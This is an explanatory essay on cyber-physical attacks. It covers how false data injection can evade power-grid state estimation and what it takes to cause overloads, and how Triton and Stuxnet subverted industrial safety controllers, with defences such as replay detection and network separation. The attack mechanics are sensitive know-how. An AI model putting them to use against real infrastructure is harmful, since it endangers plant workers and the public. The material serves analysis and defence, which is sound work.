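When only the first reading is false, the three residuals are equal in size. The first meter could be reading 1 too high, or the second or third could be reading 1 too low. Each explanation requires just one faulty meter, so the software can detect that a reading is false but cannot identify which one.

A fourth meter can settle the matter. Suppose it measures the power entering the grid at the first bus, which is the sum of the flows on that bus's two lines:

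x₁ + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ − x₂ = 5

If the first meter now reads 4 and the others are correct, a single faulty meter can explain all the readings only if it is the first one.

But if the first and third readings are both false, the four meters read 4, 1, 3 and 5. The first three fit the angles 4 and 1, for which the fourth should read 7. The software detects a problem, and the usual rule removes the fourth meter, which is accurate. The remaining three then fit the false state exactly. The A320 that crashed near Perpignan rejected its one working angle-of-attack sensor in much the same way.

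The relation between detection and identification is general. Let s be the smallest number of meters that an attacker must falsify to leave no residual, which is the smallest number of non-zero entries in Hc for any non-zero c. Apart from errors small enough to pass as noise, the software can detect any attack on fewer than s meters. It can always identify the false readings only if there are fewer than s/2 of them:

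| Grid | s | Always detectable | Always identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with three meters | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle with four meters | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 300-bus test grid | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The last row means that three well-chosen false readings among 1,122 can make the software identify an uncompromised meter as faulty, and four can leave no residual.

### How many meters an attacker needs

Liu and colleagues found attacks that needed only four meters in all five of their test grids, which ranged from 9 to 300 buses. Four meters can be enough because most meter readings don't depend on the voltage angle at any given bus. If a single line connects a bus to the rest of the grid, the angle at that bus affects only the flow readings at the two ends of the line and the power readings at the two buses it connects.

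An attacker who cannot choose which meters to control needs many more. Liu and colleagues prove that any k meters are enough if

k > m − n

An attacker who controls any two meters in the three-meter triangle is guaranteed an undetectable attack. In the 300-bus grid, the same guarantee requires 823 meters, or 73% of them. With a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack still existed about 60% of the time in that grid and about 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid.

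These figures count any error in the estimate, including errors useless to the attacker. An attacker who wanted to introduce a chosen error at one bus without changing the estimate elsewhere typically needed to compromise about 10 meters, and always fewer than 40 in the 300-bus grid. Doing this at ten buses at once took between 55 and 140 meters.

### Which meters to protect

In the triangle, protecting any two of the three meters rules out an undetectable attack, because two correct readings determine both angles. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that, in general, detecting every attack of the form Hc is possible if and only if the protected meters include a set of "basic" measurements, which are just enough to determine the whole state.

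If the protected meters determine the state, any change c to the state must alter at least one of their readings, which the attacker cannot falsify. Otherwise, some change c affects none of their readings, and the attacker can produce it by falsifying only unprotected meters. Full protection therefore requires at least as many secure readings as there are unknowns in the state, or roughly a quarter of the meters in the 300-bus grid.

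Protecting only some meters can still make an attack harder. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) calculates a security index for each meter, which is the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to change that meter's reading undetected. Meters with a low index are good candidates for protection or extra sensors nearby.

A phasor measurement unit measures phase angles directly. According to *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (2022), one secured unit guarantees correct angles at its own bus and all neighbouring ones. But *Hidden Attacks on Power Grid* (2014) points out that these units take their time from civilian GPS signals, so a GPS spoofer could corrupt their measurements without accessing the control centre's network.

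*Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) warns that parts of the grid may become unobservable even when the defender detects an attack. In the three-meter triangle, discarding two suspect readings leaves one equation for two unknown angles.

### Recovering the true state

The rule that fewer than s/2 readings may be false applies to a single set of readings. Several sets taken in succession can reveal more, because an error that affects few sensors at first may affect others as the system changes. Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for a linear system in which a matrix A turns each state into the next and a matrix C turns the state into sensor readings. Software can recover the state from T successive sets of readings, whichever q sensors are under attack, if and only if

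|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

Here z is the difference between two possible states, and supp lists the sensors where that difference would appear. As before, any two states must differ on more than 2q sensors, but the differences may now appear at any point during the T steps. With T = 1, this is the rule that s must exceed 2q. Waiting longer than n steps, where n is the number of state variables, does not reveal differences at any more sensors.

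*Sparsity in control problems* (2026) states the equivalent condition that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed. The four-meter triangle meets this condition for q = 1 because any two of its meters determine both angles, but the three-meter triangle does not meet it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout and that the others have no noise. It also does not provide a fast method, because finding the smallest set of falsified sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues therefore use an approximation that minimizes the total error instead of the number of falsified sensors.

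In simulations of a 14-bus grid with five generators and 35 sensors, one state-estimation method recovered the grid's state in all 200 runs when up to four sensors were under attack, and in more than 90% with up to 12. However, the simulations chose both the attacked sensors and the false values at random, so they are weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who picks the worst combination.

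The team also exempted one sensor from attack because the other 34 cannot determine the grid's state without it. It was the only sensor that measured a generator's rotor angle directly. By the exact condition, this grid has no guaranteed protection against even one compromised sensor unless the rotor-angle sensor is secured. The general limit for 35 sensors is 17 compromised sensors. Almost all linear systems reach that limit, but "almost all" refers to systems whose matrices are filled with arbitrary numbers. In a real grid's matrices, most entries are zero, and a few sensors can matter far more than the rest.

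Faster methods work only under certain conditions. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes one that splits the state into parts and decides each by majority vote, but it requires a stricter condition than recovery itself does. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* describes a method that requires a weaker condition. It looks for a value that recurs among several candidate states, and it fails if the attacker can make enough candidates agree on a false value.

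### From a false estimate to an overloaded line

A false estimate does no physical harm until an operator or a program acts on it. In *Time Stepped Cyber Physical Simulation of DoS, DoD, and FDI Attacks* (2026), false voltage readings could mislead the operator of a simulated 14-bus grid, but the grid stayed stable. Altered values for power demand did push voltages outside their limits.

The most studied way to cause damage is through dispatch, the software that regularly sets each generator's output to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line. The control centre knows what its generators produce, so the attacker cannot freely falsify generation figures. In the triangle, the false angles 4 and 1 imply that 7 units of power enter at the first bus. If the control centre knows that a generator there produces 5, the attack fails. Attackers in these studies therefore make demand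 seem to move from one place to another while the total stays the same. Operators might notice a large shift, so the simulations also limit how much the apparent demand at each bus can change.

Suppose a line is rated at 100 megawatts and runs at that limit because it carries cheap power to customers. If false readings make the flow look like 90 megawatts, the operator will send another 10 down the line and overload it by 10%. But if the line carries 70 and appears to carry 60, the operator has no reason to change anything, because the line's rating wasn't limiting the flow.

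In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated attacks on a 24-bus grid. With the original line ratings, even an attacker who controlled every meter could not cause an overload. When attacks could change the apparent demand at each bus by at most 20%, none altered the flow on its target line by more than 1%.

The team then halved all the line ratings to create congestion, and attacks began to cause overloads. One attack, with a 30% limit on demand changes, overloaded its target line and three others in a more realistic AC model. The team had to raise some of the halved ratings again to make the calculation work, so the size of these overloads does not predict what would happen in any real grid.

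### The reserve for one failure

Most large grids also follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep running within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. Contingency analysis, a program that runs after state estimation, simulates these losses one at a time and passes new limits to dispatch.

Suppose two identical parallel lines are each rated at 100 megawatts continuously and 115 for a short time. If one fails, the other must carry everything, so the rule limits the total to 115, or 57.5 on each line. If false readings hide 10 megawatts when the measured total is at that limit, the true total is 125, or 62.5 on each line. This uses up part of the reserve, but each line is still far below its continuous rating. If one line then fails, the other must carry 125 megawatts, about 9% above its short-term limit.

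In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks...* (2020), Chu, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on an artificial 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas. They first tried attacks designed using Liang and colleagues' method. At peak demand, the most heavily loaded transformer carried 77% of its rating. The attack calculation predicted that this transformer would be overloaded, but the true flow through it did not change.

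They then assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the control centre's software. Even when the attacker could change apparent demand by up to 90%, attacks on the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers caused no overload in normal operation. In 8 of 25 cases, an attack would have caused an overload after a particular failure. When demand changes were limited to 10%, seven of these overloads were below 10% and the largest was 11%. One attack required false readings at more than 800 buses.

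Chu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can cause the necessary line failure could black out the grid by disconnecting several lines, without falsifying any readings. The attacker could also wait for the line to fail. If it fails once a year on average, the chance on any given day is about 0.3%, though it would be higher in a storm.

An overloaded line also takes time to heat up, and operators may fix the original fault in that time. If they don't, a protective relay that takes its own measurement of the line's current can disconnect the line. This protects the line but shifts its power onto others, which may then overload. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes the same process, in which underestimated loads lead dispatch to send too much power over congested lines, resulting in cascading failures under severe conditions.

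The reassuring result depends on the grid. No line in the artificial Texas grid carried more than 90% of its rating before the attack, and a grid short of capacity would have less room to absorb one. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021), by most of the same team, reached a similar conclusion using a simulated control centre built on commercial software. The team added a detector that uses trusted historical data to look for unusual demand patterns. In their demonstration, it flagged an attack that the residual test had missed, before the false state estimate reached contingency analysis or dispatch.

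### What the attacker has to know

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is hard to carry out. The layout of a grid changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. However, Teixeira and colleagues note that readings often travel to the control centre over unencrypted links, so an attacker might not need to enter a substation. They also show that, in the linear model, an attack can remain undetectable when conditions change elsewhere in the grid, as long as the lines with falsified flow readings are unaffected.

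The DC model is another possible weakness, because real control centres often use the full, nonlinear AC equations. An attack designed for the DC model then leaves some residual, which should be noticeable if the attack is large. But when Teixeira and colleagues tested this on real control-centre software with a 27-bus network, very large false values still passed undetected. Liang and colleagues showed that an attacker can also satisfy the AC equations by using local readings to estimate the state of only the part of the grid under attack.

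An attacker may not need full knowledge of the grid either. *Can Attackers with Limited Information Exploit Historical Data* (2017) considers an attacker who knows one part of the grid and uses past data to make up for missing information about the rest. It reports line overloads in simulation even when the information about the rest was inaccurate. However, its dispatch model did not include the full set of N−1 limits that later stopped such attacks on the artificial Texas grid.

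Recent work has moved towards modelling attackers more realistically. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) criticises several earlier studies for not testing how such attacks change the flow on transmission lines. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) argues that researchers overstate an attack's reach if they ignore the meters the attacker cannot alter, because the false readings must still be consistent with the readings from those meters. It also warns against judging an attack only by how often it evades detection, since a false reading can be hard to detect simply because it changes very little.

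## Triton and Stuxnet: two attacks on industrial controllers

In a factory or refinery, an intruder may take over a controller, the industrial computer that reads the sensors, operates valves and motors, and supplies the values on the operators' screens. An attacker who falsifies meter readings in a power grid, by contrast, leaves the control centre's software intact. Two well-documented attacks took over controllers. In 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to alter the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and a check inside the controllers shut the plant down. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, put Iranian uranium centrifuges under harmful stress while feeding the monitoring software recordings of normal operation.

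### A separate system for emergencies

Chemical plants usually have two control systems. The first runs production continuously. The second, an independent safety instrumented system, acts only when it has to shut the process down, for example because the pressure is too high. LMU's *Safety Systems* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that the two should have separate hardware, software and networks, and that different teams should maintain them. A fault or mistake in one should then leave the other working.

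The Saudi plant used Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Each has three main processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so one faulty processor cannot block a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. The controller also checks that the three copies of the program match.

The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the use of the malware to June and August 2017. The intruders reached the safety system through the company's other networks, from which it was not fully separated. They altered the software in the controllers' memory, but bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye, whose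 Mandiant team investigated and traced the shutdown to a failed validation check that compared the program code on the redundant processors.

The plant's owner investigated the shutdown and found the intruders, but the check had worked only because the intruders had made a programming mistake. The check compared the three processors with one another, so it would probably have found nothing wrong if the malware had changed all three in the same way without causing an error. The three angle-of-attack sensors that froze at the same angle on an Airbus A330 would have passed a vote for the same reason. To detect a matching change in all three processors, an engineer would have to compare their software with a trusted copy stored elsewhere.

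### What the intruders wanted

The malware, the shutdown and its immediate cause are well established. The FBI reports that the intruders later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed an indictment of one of the institute's employees.

The attackers' aim is less certain. Security Affairs quotes Mandiant's assessment, made with "moderate confidence", that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and shut the plant down by accident. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* describes the main argument for this assessment. The intruders already had access to the ordinary control system and could have stopped the plant from there, so they did not need to attack the safety system if they only wanted a shutdown.

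This is a good argument that the attackers' goal was not a shutdown, but it does not show that they had decided to cause an explosion or a gas release. They may have wanted the option of causing one later. FireEye Mandiant later found the same group at a second critical facility, which suggests that its interest went beyond one plant.

### A safety system that fails silently

Disabling a safety system does not damage anything by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes a US government analysis which explains that a process that is working correctly will continue to do so, but that the combination with a second attack on the process "could be very damaging". The danger can be expressed as

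accidents per year = upsets per year × chance that the safety system fails when needed

Suppose a process gets dangerously out of control once every ten years, and the safety system fails to stop one in a thousand of these upsets. The expected accident rate is then one every 10,000 years. If someone disables the safety system without being noticed, the expected rate rises to one every ten years.

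Even then, the plant could run for a long time without harm, because the chance of an upset in any six months would be only about 5%. But an intruder who also controls the ordinary process, as this one apparently did, can cause an upset with near certainty. The operators would then learn that their safety system no longer worked only when they needed it. A test might reveal the problem earlier, unless the altered controller gave the expected answers. Mechanical protections such as spring-loaded relief valves would still work, since they contain no software, but they cover only some of the ways a process can fail.

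### Recorded readings in the centrifuge plant

Stuxnet targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier atoms. It contained two different attacks. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs them from the malware's code and from photographs and video of the plant. The earlier and more complex attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges, increasing the stress on their rotors.

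Iran's centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system to keep the others running when one failed. When a centrifuge vibrated too much, valves cut it off from the others. Isolating centrifuges could raise the pressure in the remaining ones, so each group also had an exhaust valve to release excess gas. One controller handled the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges, and Stuxnet infected that controller.

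Before the attack, the malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. It then replayed them in a loop to the controller's normal program, which kept running and passed them to the operators' screens and the alarm software. The program's commands no longer reached the valves. Meanwhile, the malware blocked the outflow of gas, and the pressure rose.

The exhaust valves had their own small pressure controllers, but these were not an independent check because they took their calibration settings from the infected controller. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the malware changed these settings so that any pressure, however high, counted as normal and the valves stayed shut.

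### Why more readings would not have helped

The recording consisted of real readings from normal operation, so each value was within its usual range, and the values agreed with one another and with the physics of the process. An attacker who invents false readings for a power grid has to calculate values that fit the grid's equations, but replaying a recording requires no such calculation.

Adding sensors to the same controller would not have changed this, because the malware could have recorded those too. More readings help only if some reach the operators by a route the intruder does not control.

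A short loop can be detected because real sensor noise never repeats exactly. A 21-second recording repeats about 171 times an hour. If software takes one reading a second and the last digit of each is effectively random, the chance that 21 genuine readings in a row match the previous 21 is at most one in 10²¹. An exact repeat would therefore be almost conclusive evidence of a replay. However, an attacker who expected this check could use a longer recording or add fresh noise.

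A test that disturbs the process slightly and looks for the effect is harder for an attacker to defeat. If a worker partly closes a valve by hand and the displayed pressure does not change, the display is wrong. The worker has to move the valve without using the infected controller, which could ignore the command or fake the expected response.

The most direct protection would have been a pressure gauge with its own sensor, wiring and display, which would have shown the pressure rising while the screens showed it steady. That disagreement would have been reason enough to stop and investigate.

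### The speed attack and the sound of the rotors

In 2009, the attackers introduced a simpler attack on a different set of controllers, the ones that set the rotors' speed. It ran about once a month. The first time, it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute, within a period of 15 minutes. The next time, it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions a minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. The outward force on a rotor grows with the square of its speed, so the first change increased it by

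(84,600 / 63,000)² ≈ 1.8 times

The second change exploited vibration. A rotor starts to shake at certain critical speeds below its normal speed, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

In this attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so the program stopped updating the speeds in the controller's memory. Any display that read this memory would have kept showing the values from before the attack. Since the speed was supposed to be constant, a frozen number would have looked normal. Langner found that Stuxnet did not replay recorded readings during this attack, although many accounts say it did so here too.

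Langner argues that staff could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slowing almost to a stop and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection. If the hum follows the rotation, the first attack would also have raised its pitch from 1,050 to 1,410 cycles a second, roughly a musical fourth. A microphone connected to a separate computer could have monitored the sound continuously.

Occasional checks would have been much less useful. Suppose the two kinds of speed attack alternated monthly and a worker measured the true speed at one random moment each day. The worker would have only about a 24% chance of catching at least one of the twelve attacks in a year.

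### Damage that resembled ordinary breakage

Stuxnet's physical effects are uncertain. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. Langner infers from the malware's close monitoring of the centrifuges that the attackers wanted to shorten the rotors' lives without causing an obvious catastrophe.

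The plant's normal breakage would have helped to hide such an attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the ordinary failure rate at up to 10% a year. Production of enriched uranium also rose in the months in question, which masked any effect. With about 4,000 centrifuges running, as in the summer of 2010, a 10% rate means about 33 failures a month, give or take six by chance. If an attack broke another ten, the total of 43 would not stand out much in a single month. Counting broken machines is an independent check, but frequent ordinary failures make it slow to reveal an attack.

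### Where the checks ran and what they compared

The two attacks met several checks, with different results:

| | Triton | Stuxnet, pressure attack | Stuxnet, speed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check ran | Inside the altered safety controllers | In the infected controller and software that relied on it | Speed display: relied on the infected controller. Protection system: separate controller |
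| Evidence it used | Program code on three processors | Recorded sensor readings | Old speed values; current vibration and pressure |
| Safe state | Plant shutdown, reached automatically | Isolating centrifuges and releasing gas, blocked by the malware | Isolating broken centrifuges, still possible |
| Cost of a needless stop | Lost production | Lost production and possibly broken rotors | Lost production and possibly broken rotors |

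The check in the Triton attack had access to real evidence of the change, whereas the monitoring software at Natanz received only data supplied by Stuxnet. Both checks ran inside the equipment under attack, so location alone does not explain the different outcomes. Better-written malware might have kept the evidence of the change from the Triton check too.

The speed attack shows that a partly independent protection system can limit the consequences of a failure without being able to prevent the next one. The attackers left the protection system alone, so it could still isolate a centrifuge whose rotor had cracked. It could not prevent further failures because it did not check the speed.

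### When stopping is worth the cost

A safety system should stop a plant even when danger is fairly unlikely. If p is the probability that the danger is real, D the damage a shutdown would prevent and C the cost of stopping, then stopping makes sense when

p × D > C

If a stop costs $1 million and the damage it could prevent is $500 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability p of that damage is above 0.2%. The shutdown in Saudi Arabia was therefore a good response to a failed check, even though nobody yet knew why the check had failed and the process may have been running normally.

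Shutting down was a less favourable option at Natanz, because a centrifuge's rotor passes through its critical speeds as it slows. If 1% of rotors broke during each slowdown and each restart, stopping and restarting one group of 164 would destroy about three. A protection system that stopped the centrifuges at every doubtful reading could therefore have caused the damage the attackers intended.

Shutting down is also a poor safe state for a service people need all the time. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* is about a cyberattack that put a British power plant out of action for four days. When attackers hit American water utilities in 2026, some towns kept the water running without their automatic controls. The security company LevelBlue reports that attackers disabled controls for the well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, leaving the town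 temporarily dependent on the water stored in its tower. In Plymouth, they cut communications with two water towers and several pumping stations, but the operators maintained normal service by hand.

A water tower gives operators time, and manual operation can extend it, but many plants could not run by hand for long. In *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, Zorz (2026) reports that only 15% of respondents to an industry survey said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a programme by CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, that asks operators to rehearse working without their control systems or an internet connection.

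### Disabled alarms in American plants

A campaign in 2026 combined features of Triton and Stuxnet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and others, 2026, updated in July) describes attacks on controllers in water systems, energy facilities and local government. At one site, the intruders installed a program that preserved the logic for normal operation but overrode the instructions that maintained safe conditions. The agencies also found that changes to controllers had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without warning to the operators. The intruders also manipulated the data on operators' displays.

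The intruders at the Saudi plant had to compromise a second system to reach its emergency functions. At the American site, the same controller program handled normal operation and at least some of the safety limits, so one altered file could affect both. If the display also takes its data from that controller, the operators lose the automatic protection and their view of the problem at the same time.

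Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss, but Slowik (2026), in *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting*, knew of no physical destruction as of 27 July. Slowik names only two earlier public cases of attackers targeting industrial protection or safety functions, Triton and a 2016 attack on Ukraine's power supply, and judges that both fell short of their aims. Slowik omits Stuxnet's pressure attack, which Langner shows also targeted a protection system, although one that guarded equipment more than people. Stuxnet is the least reassuring of the three cases because the保护 system's check failed as the attackers intended. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, analyses a campaign against internet-exposed industrial systems by the Iranian group that Slowik holds responsible.

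### Keeping safety systems separate

Current US guidance, CISA and others' *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), advises operators to put safety systems and ordinary control systems in different network segments and strictly limit what passes between them. One tool for this is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Operators can then see the safety system's readings, but nobody can send it commands from the ordinary network. The diode does not check whether the readings are true, so an altered safety controller could still send false readings that look normal.

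The agencies warn against relying on isolation alone, because people connect networks that were meant to be separate and misconfigure the barriers between them. At Natanz, for example, Langner says the attackers reached isolated systems through contractors, who carried the malware in on their own laptops and USB sticks. The FBI therefore recommends that the computers used to program a safety system never connect to any other network, and that staff scan every storage device before connecting it to those computers.

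Many controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to their program, whether or not the controller's software detects an intruder. The FBI advises plants to sound an alarm whenever a safety controller's switch is set to allow programming. The switch doesn't help if the program is already malicious. In their 2026 advisory, the agencies tell operators to check the program before locking it in and to compare it with a known good version. They also advise checking backups, since a copy made after the intrusion may contain the same malicious changes.
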